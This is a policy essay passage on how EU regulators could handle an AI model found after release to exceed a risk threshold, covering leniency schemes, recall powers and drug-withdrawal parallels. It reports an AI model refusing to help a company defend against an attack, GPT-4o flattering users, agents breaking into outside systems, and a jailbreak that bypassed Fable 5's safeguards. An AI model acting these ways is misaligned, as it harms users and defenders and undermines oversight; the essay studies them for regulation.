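The receipt matters if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it imposes no fine or licence suspension if certain conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of when he should have known about it.

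NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. The number now generally exceeds 10,000 a month (NASA's *CALLBACK*). These figures show that people trust the system, but they don't measure how many accidents it has prevented.

The scheme would be hard to copy for M. NASA describes the reports as coming from individuals, not businesses, and a report that has to name the model would also reveal the company. The scheme would work better for sharing general lessons. An engineer could report that a certain software bug had halved a model's score, without naming the model, and other developers could check for the same bug.

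The FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) describes a separate policy for companies, under which the FAA forgoes enforcement when they detect, disclose and promptly correct their own violations. That policy is closer to what an AI regulator would need.

### Whether leniency works

Many companies have used the Audit Policy, but often for minor violations. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Big field, small potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002; Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to involve missing or faulty paperwork than illegal emissions.

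*Corporate self policing and the environment* reached a similar result with a different method, comparing all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that broke environmental law in the same period but did not use it. Companies that used the policy tended to be larger and to disclose violations of reporting requirements.

Companies may have chosen not to report serious violations, or the policy's exclusion of serious harm may have deterred them. By 2000 the EPA had not yet used that exclusion to refuse anyone, but a company could not be sure this would continue. Neither comparison measures how many serious violations companies found but did not report.

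Researchers disagree about whether enforcement makes companies more willing to report. The study of 551 companies found no evidence that it does. But regulators had caught every company in the comparison group, so many of those companies had presumably been inspected too, which could hide an effect. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Their result seems more plausible to me, since a company that doesn't expect anyone to check for violations gains little from a reduced fine.

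In 2011, Toffel and Short reported that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better. Regulators also inspected these facilities less. These results are encouraging, but facilities that chose to report may have been planning to improve anyway.

Leniency can also work well when the regulator targets one specific failure. In an initiative on unreported nitrate releases, nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 facilities and pay just over $1.4 million, or about $2,300 per company. The share of nitrate releases reported as required rose from 60% to 98%, according to EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*.

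These were also reporting violations, which researchers consider minor compared with illegal emissions. In AI law, however, a wrong report can itself be serious, as when the 22% figure took M out of the stricter class.

### Terms for an AI scheme

Like the EPA, the Commission could waive some or all of the punitive part of a fine and still collect the part that recovers the developer's gain. It could probably do this by publishing a notice on how it sets fines, as it did for cartels, without an amendment to the AI Act.

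The AI scheme would need to change the EPA's definition of "voluntary", which excludes anything a company finds through legally required monitoring. That could exclude most tests of systemic-risk models, because Article 55 requires evaluations and the Code requires signatories to keep their Model Reports up to date. The scheme could instead count a test as voluntary if the developer ran it earlier or more thoroughly than required. M's developer would qualify under either definition, because it had no duty to retest M after the Commission accepted its rebuttal. Its duty to report the result would not disqualify it, because the EPA gives credit for violations that a company finds voluntarily but must then report.

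The developer would also have to report before outsiders did. Outside testers often warn a company before they publish, and the company could then quickly run the same test and present the result as its own. A developer that promptly passes on such a warning deserves some reduction, perhaps 25% off the punitive part, but not the full one.

I would split the report in two, with a short notice due within 7 days of a score that casts doubt on the developer's below-threshold finding and a full report due within 21 days. In between, the developer could repeat the test on new tasks to check whether luck or leaked questions had affected the score. The short notice would not count as an admission, and the developer could withdraw it if the repeat test did not confirm the score. Without that option, developers would probably keep checking privately until they were certain.

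The developer would have to add interim safeguards within the same 7 days, such as limits on customers' use of the riskiest functions. The EPA allows 60 days to correct a violation, which would be slightly too short even for a full evaluation. The later deadlines should therefore follow the staged schedule for reclassified models, counting from the day of discovery.

Developers that concealed earlier results should get no reduction. This would include a company whose managers knew of a higher score when it filed its rebuttal, or cancelled a test to avoid getting one. Otherwise a developer could keep a bad result secret while that was profitable and report it when someone else was about to find it.

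The 1991 programme forgave companies for failing to report old studies, but only once and for a fixed payment per study. The AI Office could make a similar one-time offer. For example, developers could have six months to report undisclosed scores from before 2027 and pay a modest fixed amount, after which the exclusion would apply without exceptions. This might bring in results that nobody outside the companies knows about.

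Confidentiality is harder because people harmed by a model may need the developer's records to prove their case. The EPA opposes state laws that keep environmental audits secret, partly because they hide evidence from people who were harmed. EU cartel law compromises by protecting only some documents. Under a 2014 directive, national courts cannot order a company to disclose its leniency statement, but they can order it to disclose documents that existed anyway.

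An AI scheme could protect the written admission in the same way, but not the scores or transcripts. A person harmed by M on day 150 could then obtain the results of the day-200 test, but not the developer's letter explaining its mistake. A Commission notice could not bind national courts, so this protection would need legislation. The Commission should still publish M's new class, because customers need to know it.

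### The objection that leniency rewards late testing

A developer that knows it will face only a light penalty if it reports its own mistakes may release a model after a quick test and test it properly later. It would have the income from an early launch, and if the later test showed that the model was above the threshold, it could apply for leniency.

Recovering the developer's gain reduces this incentive, provided that the Commission counts the profit from launching early as well as the money saved on testing. The computing for a better test of M might have cost only $14,000, so taking back that saving alone would deter nobody. If the better test would have delayed M's release by four weeks, and M makes a profit of €250,000 a day, the gain from launching early is €7 million.

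But the more a developer has to pay when it reports, the less reason it has to report. Suppose the punitive part for M would be €13 million, the same share of turnover as Facebook's fine in the WhatsApp case. The developer would pay €7 million if it reported, and €20 million if it stayed silent and was found out. On these figures alone, reporting is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above 35%. If the Commission doubled the fine for developers that had known and kept quiet, the break-even chance would fall to about 18%. A leniency scheme therefore needs to punish silence more harshly as well as treat reports mildly.

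The Commission could also base the size of the reduction on how thorough the original test was. Pfaff and Sanchirico recommend basing fines on how hard a company investigated. A developer that had met a minimum standard before release, such as several attempts per task and a reasonable token budget, could get the full waiver. One that had run only a cursory test could get half. Adopting the EPA's rule against repeat violations would also stop a developer from using leniency for every launch.

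These terms would not completely remove the incentive to test carelessly, because a developer might still gamble that its first result was right. Without leniency, however, the same developer could run the same careless test and never test the model again.

### M's developer on day 200

Suppose M's developer runs a larger test as part of a planned review and gets 55% on day 200. Under the proposed terms, it sends the short notice and limits the riskiest functions by day 207. It repeats the test on new tasks, gets a similar score and files its full report by day 221. On the staged schedule, it completes the evaluation and adjusts its safeguards by day 290.

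The first limits would come 130 days earlier than in the original case, where outsiders published on day 270 and the limits began on day 337. With the strong safeguards assumed for the staged schedule, total exposure up to day 513 falls from about 389 units to 285. With the weak safeguards, it falls from about 459 to 407. Both reductions again assume that people cannot download the weights.

The fine depends on how the developer found the result and what it did next. The table assumes that the developer's original test was careless but met the minimum standard, and it uses the same €7 million gain and €13 million punitive part.

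| What the developer did | Reduction in the punitive part | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Found the 55% in a planned retest and reported on time | 100% | €7 million |
| Found it by chance and reported on time | 75% | €10.25 million |
| Promptly passed on a warning from outside testers | 25% | €16.75 million |
| Found it on day 200 and stayed silent | None | At least €20 million |
| Had hidden a score of 50% before release | None | At least €20 million |

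If the original test was careful, the developer faces no fine under Article 101, whether or not it reports. It might still value the scheme, because the Commission might not agree that the test was careful once it knows about the 55%. A full waiver would settle the punitive part without an argument about negligence, and a developer that was not negligent should have no gain to repay either.

Leniency would reduce the fine but not the cost of the stricter duties. Those duties would apply for as long as M stayed in the systemic-risk class, and they could easily cost more than the fine. The developer could argue that M no longer belongs in the class, since the leading models would have reached about 72% by day 200 if their scores rose steadily. But even with a reduced fine, it could avoid having to make that argument by not retesting M.

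## Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

Reclassifying Model M gives its developer new duties but leaves M on sale. The European Commission has to take a separate step to limit who can use M or remove it from the market. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

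### The Commission's powers

*Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission request measures from a provider when "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request.

The mildest step is a structured dialogue, which the AI Office may hold before the Commission requests anything. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. M's developer could make such an offer only once M was in the stricter class. It might, for instance, offer to check the identity of every customer who uses M for hacking tasks. If it broke that commitment, the Commission could reopen fine proceedings that it had closed, under its Implementing Regulation.

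The Commission can also request mitigation measures if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. A score of 55% might put M in the stricter class without meeting this condition, because the score compares M with other models and doesn't measure what harm M could help someone do. The Commission would probably also have to test M on realistic attacks.

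Under Article 93, the Commission can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover the ordinary duties of providers and the EU representatives of foreign ones. Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. If M's developer failed to evaluate M after day 344, the Commission could fine it, but could not use this part of Article 93 to request the evaluation.

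The most severe measures are restricting, withdrawing and recalling the model. Article 93 attaches no further conditions to them, so on its wording the Commission could ask a provider to withdraw a model outside the systemic-risk class. The main limit is the EU principle of proportionality.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens fine proceedings. Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation allows this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. The Commission can then keep a model off the market while it investigates.

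On day 330, M's developer has arguably broken no rule, because the Commission had accepted its rebuttal. From day 344, the developer is breaching its duty to evaluate M, because the Act gives it no extra time to comply. The Commission would therefore be able to show a prima facie infringement on the first day of M's new status, but it would still need to show urgency.

The developer could also challenge the power itself. The Regulation's stated legal basis is two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fine proceedings. The Act's chapter on supervising model providers does not mention interim measures, whereas the Digital Services Act expressly provides for them. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already covers withdrawal and that the Regulation only makes it faster. No court has ruled on this. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*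 (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers over models extend.

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no measure under Article 93.

### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching the market when it is already in the supply chain. Recalling a system means trying to get it back from the organisations that use it, take it out of service or disable it.

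These definitions suit a physical product, which can be in a warehouse or in a customer's hands. If M runs only on its developer's computers, customers have no copy to return, so withdrawal could mean refusing new customers and recall could mean cutting off existing ones. If the developer has published M's weights, withdrawal could mean deleting the download page, and recall could mean asking everyone with a copy to delete it.

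The definition of recall covers measures "aiming" at a result, so by analogy a developer might comply by sending a deletion notice, even if most people ignore it. To prevent developers from arguing this, a Commission request should list the actions it requires, the model version and the countries covered.

### What an order can reach

| How people get M | What the developer can stop | Likely speed | What remains |
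|---|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's computers | All use of the service | Hours | Saved answers, and smaller models that customers trained on them |
| Through cloud companies with licensed copies | Use through those companies, if the contracts allow it | Hours to days | Any copy the developer cannot switch off remotely |
| By downloading the weights | New downloads from its own page | Hours | Every existing copy, and every altered version |

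A developer that hosts its own model can disable it by refusing requests. Constantin reported in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) that OpenAI was building an automated shutdown for its systems. A developer could also block only users in the EU, identified by their billing and IP addresses, though some would get around this by routing their traffic through another country.

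Article 93 applies to the provider of the model and not to the cloud companies that host it, so M's developer would have to rely on its contracts to get those companies to stop running M. If a contract gave a cloud company the right to run M for two years, the company might demand compensation or refuse to stop.

Published weights are much harder to recall. In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the model WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because the team had forgotten to test it for toxic answers. People had already downloaded it and posted copies elsewhere. A developer can't disable such copies, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

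Sites that host copies of a model can remove them on their own initiative, but may do so unevenly. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, and many were still there in November.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

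The clearest case of a government forcing a released model offline took place in the United States. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted security partners.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to bypass its safeguards. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the next day the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The formal order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

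The order used export controls to bar only foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in every region. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) includes a copy of Amazon's notice, stamped 1:26 a.m. on 13 June without a time zone. That is about 4 hours after the order if the stamp is in universal time, or 11 hours if it is in Pacific time.

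Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the report's contents. The presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw (The Hacker News, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported that officials also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. Some experts considered the use of export law legally dubious, according to Gizmodo.

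Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but comparing the model with weaker ones, as it did, is the right kind of test. If much weaker models can do the same thing, the result is little evidence that the stronger one is especially dangerous. The government issued its order less than a day after Amazon's call, too soon for a thorough comparison. M's regulator, by contrast, took 60 days to confirm the outsiders' result.

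On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, after ordinary users had been without it for almost 19 days. Cloud companies were to restore access later.

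### Other restrictions since 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling back an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the update had made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI could restore the older version for everyone because it hosted the model. In November 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after a US senator complained that the model had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. People could still download the weights.

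Developers have also limited models before a general release, when there are no existing users to cut off. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. The model was ready for a general launch about two weeks later (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). In September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), and OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

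None of these cases began with a later test that overturned a below-threshold finding. They show how quickly developers can act and what hinders them, but not how the Commission would treat M.

### Partial measures

**User verification** lets known customers keep access to a model while others lose it. It suits dangerous functions with few legitimate users, such as security teams looking for flaws in their own software. The Fable order shows that the developer must be able to check the criterion. A developer can ask for a business registration or an employer's confirmation before it opens an account, but it needs time to set up these checks.

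**Removing tools** works only if users can't replace them. M's developer could switch off the web browser and code-running service it provides, but customers who use M through an API could connect it to tools on their own computers.

A token cap has a similar weakness. If the rise from 22% to 55% came from about six doublings of the token budget, a cap of 2 million tokens per task might bring M back to around 22%. But a user could stop at the cap, ask M to summarise its progress, and continue in a new session, so the developer would have to look for linked sessions and accounts.

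**Limits on topics** usually depend on a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic trained a new classifier before Fable 5 returned. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 passed the blocked requests to an older model, so users could still get an answer.

Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose M gets 1 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones would block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

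Some of the harmless requests that a topic limit blocks may be urgent. After Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, it turned to GLM 5.2, a model with published weights, because a commercial model had refused to help with its defence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A topic limit should therefore let verified defenders get an exemption quickly.

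### The cost to businesses built on the model

More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the US government to lift the Fable ban. They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). An unnamed lawyer quoted in the article warned that developers might stop volunteering models for government tests if a disputed result could lead to a sudden ban.

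Forrester's *Total Recall* considered substantial damage to businesses unlikely, because few had built products on a model that had just come out. But M would have been on the market for 344 days. If 2,000 businesses had built products on it, and each needed ten days of an engineer's time at €500 a day to switch to another model, the total cost would be €10 million. Each business would also have to retest its product, since a different model can fail in different ways.

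Giving customers notice would reduce this disruption. The Commission could immediately bar M's developer from taking new customers, give existing customers 30 days to move, and require the developer to switch off the riskiest functions in the meantime. This would be reasonable if the danger came from a few functions that most businesses don't use.

### Proportionality for M as a hosted service

Under EU law, a measure must be suitable for its aim, no more burdensome than necessary, and not out of proportion to what it achieves. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court held that the EU institutions could act without complete proof of danger, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. It upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists disagreed about the risk to people.

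Withdrawing a hosted M is suitable because it would stop all use through the service. Whether it is necessary depends on how well milder limits work. Suppose the developer follows the staged schedule, with limits from day 337 and better safeguards from day 420. The table compares keeping those limits with withdrawing M from day 344 to day 420. It uses the earlier exposure unit (one day of misuse with no extra safeguards) and profit figure (€250,000 a day).

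| | Limits block 60% of misuse | Limits block 20% of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure if M stays available with limits | 30 units | 61 units |
| Exposure if the developer withdraws M | 0 | 0 |
| Profit lost through withdrawal | €19 million | €19 million |
| Profit lost per unit avoided | About €625,000 | About €310,000 |

Withdrawal is about twice as cost-effective when the limits are weak, so the Commission should test the limits before deciding. The figures leave out the cost to customers and the chance that misusers would move to another model.

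How much each unit of exposure matters depends on what M adds to the tools people already have. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and its criteria also suit M. The scale rates a technique by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. M would score high on the last criterion because the outsiders published their method. Its score on the first would depend on whether attackers could get the same help from the leading models.

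On the facts given, restricting M is easier to defend than withdrawing it. Withdrawal would become proportionate if the developer refused to add limits, if testers easily got round them, or if the Commission found that M gave real help, unavailable elsewhere, with a mass-casualty weapon.

### Proportionality for M as published weights

If M's developer published the weights on day 0, withdrawal is less suitable because it mostly affects future downloads. Suppose people had made 40,000 copies by day 344 and were downloading another 100 a day. Removing the page from day 344 until day 420 would prevent at most 7,600 of the 47,600 copies that people would otherwise have made by then, or 16%, and fewer if other sites offered the same file.

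Stopping new downloads could still be proportionate, since it places little burden on the developer and makes M slightly harder for casual misusers to find. The Commission could also ask the developer not to publish versions of M with further training, and to tell other hosting sites that it has withdrawn M. If the developer also runs M as a service, the Commission could request the same limits as for a hosted model, but these would not affect downloaded copies.

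A full recall would be hard to justify because it would mostly burden harmless users. Hospitals, universities and companies would probably delete their copies if asked, but someone planning an attack would ignore the request and keep a working model.

As a result, the Commission can do least about M once its weights are published, which is also when M is hardest to control. It has more influence before publication, when it decides whether to accept a rebuttal. It could ask for more thorough elicitation from a developer that plans to publish the weights than from one that will host the model and can switch it off.

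## What drug withdrawals show about reversing an approval

When the Commission accepted the rebuttal for Model M, it acted much as a drug regulator does when it reads a company's test results and decides on what terms a product can be sold. The US Food and Drug Administration has been reversing such decisions for decades, often because a later trial contradicted an earlier one. The drug, like M's weights, is the same as when it was approved, and only the evidence about it has changed.

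### How the FDA withdraws an approval

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves its application. Section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lists the grounds on which the agency must take the approval back. The main ones are:

- experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe;
- new evidence, including "tests by new methods", means that the company has no longer shown the drug to be safe;
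- new information, read together with the old, leaves no substantial evidence that the drug works;
- the application contained an untrue statement of material fact.

The first three grounds apply whether or not the original testing was careless. The AI Act's grounds for reopening M's acceptance are narrower. They don't clearly cover a testing technique invented on day 200, whereas US drug law expressly covers new methods.

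To withdraw a drug's approval, the FDA has to publish its reasons and offer the company a hearing. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", according to the Social Security Administration's text of *P.L. 75–717* (1938). The company then gets an expedited hearing under eCFR's *§ 314.150 Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*. The secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, but still gave patients about 90 days to switch.

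A current case involves two of the grounds. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a rare autoimmune disease, in October 2021 based on one trial with 331 patients. The agency's drug centre alleges in the Federal Register (2026) that the first analysis of the trial showed no statistically significant advantage on the main measure. According to the centre, company staff who could see which patients had received the drug then picked nine cases for a second review, and reviewers changed five of them to "sustained remission", which made the result significant. It also alleges that the company never told the FDA about the first analysis.

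The agency learned of this from an expert report that shareholders filed in court in May 2025. In April 2026 it proposed withdrawal for lack of evidence and for untrue statements by the company. The lack of evidence might still justify withdrawal even if the company could show that its statements were true. Amgen, which now owns the drug's maker, contested the withdrawal in July (Amgen, 2026). The EU formally reversed its own authorisation in August, according to *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026).

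### Accelerated approval and the 2022 reform

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check the real benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval through a faster procedure than usual.

Until Congress changed the law in December 2022, that procedure still included a full hearing, and companies could be slow to start their trials. Under the current text in vLex's *Expedited Approval of Drugs For Serious Or Life-Threatening Diseases Or Conditions*, the FDA can require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. The agency also sets the trial's conditions, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. Failing to run the trial with due diligence is itself a ground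 for withdrawal.

The company now gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and a written appeal. The FDA must also take public comments and, if the company asks, convene an advisory committee unless one has already met on the matter. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* notes that the law sets no deadlines for these steps, so the expedited procedure could still be slow.

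Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, was the first to go through the new procedure. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and decided about seven months later, in February 2024, much faster than in the Makena case, which ran under the old rules.

### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In the trial behind its approval, 463 women received weekly injections of the hormone or a placebo. About 36% of those on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on the placebo. The FDA granted accelerated approval in February 2011, treating fewer early births as a sign that babies would probably be healthier. It required a larger trial to check whether they were.

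That trial enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries, and its results came out in March 2019. In the hormone group, 11.0% of births occurred before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% in the placebo group. Serious complications affected 5.6% of newborns in the hormone group and 5.0% in the placebo group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The company disputed that the new trial had refuted the old one. About 60% of the women in the new trial were from Russia and Ukraine, and its participants were at much lower risk of early birth than those in the first trial, so the drug might still have helped women at high risk. The FDA's staff replied that the American participants showed no convincing benefit either. Outside advisers voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019.

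The agency proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the hearing took place only two years later. By then the advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. The commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval on 6 April 2023, with effect from the same day, as the FDA announced. Fortune (2023) called it the first time the agency had forced such a drug off the market, since other makers had given in voluntarily. (The FDA had removed one use of the cancer drug Avastin over its maker's objections in 2011, but Avastin stayed on sale for others.)

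The withdrawal was not retroactive, so twelve years of sales remained lawful even though the drug had probably never worked. That supports starting M's stricter status on day 344, at least for a developer that was open about its tests. The FDA had required the second trial in advance and the company had agreed to it, but the company could still dispute the result by arguing that the trial had tested the wrong women. M's developer could object in a similar way to the outsiders' token budget.

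### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx left the market because it harmed patients. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients published in 2000, 0.4% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that the rates differed because naproxen protected the heart, not because Vioxx damaged it. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right. The FDA added the findings to the label in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

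A placebo-controlled trial did settle it. Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, and 46 of the 1,287 patients taking it had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, without an FDA order. By then about 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx.

The choice of comparison caused the four years of doubt. It is also a weak point in the case against M, because nobody has rerun the leading models under the outsiders' conditions.

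### How long reversals take

| Drug | Approved | Evidence against it | Withdrawn | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | May 1999 | September 2004 (placebo trial) | September 2004, by its maker | Under a month |
| Makena | February 2011 | March 2019 | April 2023, against its maker's wishes | 49 months |
| Pepaxto | February 2021 | July 2021 | February 2024, against its maker's wishes | 31 months |
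| Zepzelca (one use) | June 2020 | June 2026 | September 2026, with its maker's agreement | Under 4 months |

How quickly an approval is withdrawn seems to depend mostly on whether the company contests it. Zepzelca, a lung cancer drug, failed a trial with 724 patients. Those who took it alone lived a median of 8.7 months, against 10.7 on ordinary chemotherapy, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026). The maker said it would ask the FDA to withdraw the approval for previously treated patients, and the agency did so 110 days after the results came out. The company had less to lose because the drug is still on sale for a different stage of treatment.

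Larger studies measure the whole time from approval to withdrawal. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed 166 accelerated approvals of cancer treatments granted between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024 the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, and 30 had been withdrawn after a median of 3.8 years. The true median is probably longer, because this one leaves out the 34 approvals that were still waiting for an outcome.

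Approvals reached an outcome after a median of 3.0 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval, and 6.0 years if it was not. Companies may start trials sooner for drugs they expect to succeed, so an early start might not halve the wait by itself. Still, this comparison is the best evidence for the 2022 rule on starting trials before approval.

Many confirmatory trials run late. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026) looked at US cancer drugs approved on trials with no comparison group in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. Of the 67 approvals still awaiting confirmation in August 2025, 18 (27%) had passed their deadline. The newest count, Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, covers all diseases and found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026. The median delay was 4.6 months, seven requirements were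 more than a year late, and the longest delay was almost five years.

Safety studies can also lag. The FDA required one for Tavneos in 2021 because safety data on the drug were limited. Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the company had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, the agency had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug.

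### Measures short of withdrawal

The FDA far more often leaves a drug on sale with added warnings or conditions than withdraws it. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the agency approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median follow-up of almost 12 years, they counted 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label), 59 safety announcements and only 3 withdrawals for safety reasons.

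A 2007 law let the FDA order label changes instead of negotiating them. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or object, and discussions may last another 30. The agency then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. The process can take 90 days, plus the time the FDA takes to read the reply.

The same law lets the FDA restrict how a drug reaches patients. The agency can require special training for doctors, limit which pharmacies stock the drug, or require patients to have regular blood tests. It can impose these restrictions on a drug already on sale when it learns of "new safety information", and the company normally has 120 days to submit a plan.

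The diabetes drug Avandia shows the advantage of a measure that is easy to undo. A 2007 analysis of 42 trials linked it to a 43% increase in the odds of a heart attack. In September 2010 the FDA restricted it to patients who could not control their diabetes with other drugs, while European regulators suspended it. Researchers later re-examined the records of a large trial and found no clear increase in risk, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. A regulator that restricts M because of a 55% score could relax the limits if the score turned out to come from leaked questions.

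The power the FDA gained under a 2007 law has not clearly made it faster to act on drug safety. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a review of 560 drugs that found no significant change in the time to the first safety action after the law, although some kinds of action came earlier.

Restricted distribution is the closest parallel in drug regulation to moving M into the systemic-risk class. In both cases the product stays on sale, its maker gets new duties because of new evidence, and the regulator doesn't need to prove fault. But the FDA fits its conditions to a particular danger and gives the company time to prepare them, while the AI Act immediately imposes the same four duties on every systemic-risk model.

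### Where the comparison fails

A drug trial records what happened to people, while M's 55% measures what the model can do in a test. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on who uses the model and what other resources they have. Because the harms that the stricter class is meant to prevent are rare and may be enormous, a regulator could wait indefinitely for the equivalent of Merck's 46 patients. It therefore has to act on weaker evidence than the FDA had against Vioxx, which is a reason to start with measures it can reverse.

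Weak testing also affects drugs and AI models in opposite ways. A drug company must prove that its product works, so a small or careless trial will usually fail to show a benefit and keep the drug off the market. M's developer also had the burden of proof, but it met that burden with a low score, which careless testing makes more likely. A closer parallel is a drug's side effects, which a small trial can easily miss. Developers below the compute threshold don't have to prove anything before release.

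Published weights are the other difficulty because copies of M would not run out or expire, unlike the doses of Makena that were already in clinics when the FDA withdrew the drug's approval.

Testing an AI model late is also harder to excuse than testing a drug late. Accelerated approval exists because confirmatory trials take years and some patients would die waiting. A larger test of M would have taken about four weeks. A regulator that copied accelerated approval too closely would let developers postpone tests they could finish before release. Requiring retesting as a condition of approval makes sense mainly for things nobody can test yet, such as the effect of techniques that don't exist on day 0.

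### A retest condition for M

The idea of a provisional status does carry over to AI models, with the next test and its consequences fixed in advance. In EU drug law's strict version, a conditional marketing authorisation lasts one year, and the company has to apply for renewal and report on its outstanding studies. If the company does nothing, the authorisation expires.

The Commission could have accepted M's rebuttal on similar terms. The AI Act doesn't expressly provide for conditional acceptances, so this might need an amendment or the developer's agreement. The conditions could be:

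- a retest by day 120, using better methods and a rising token budget;
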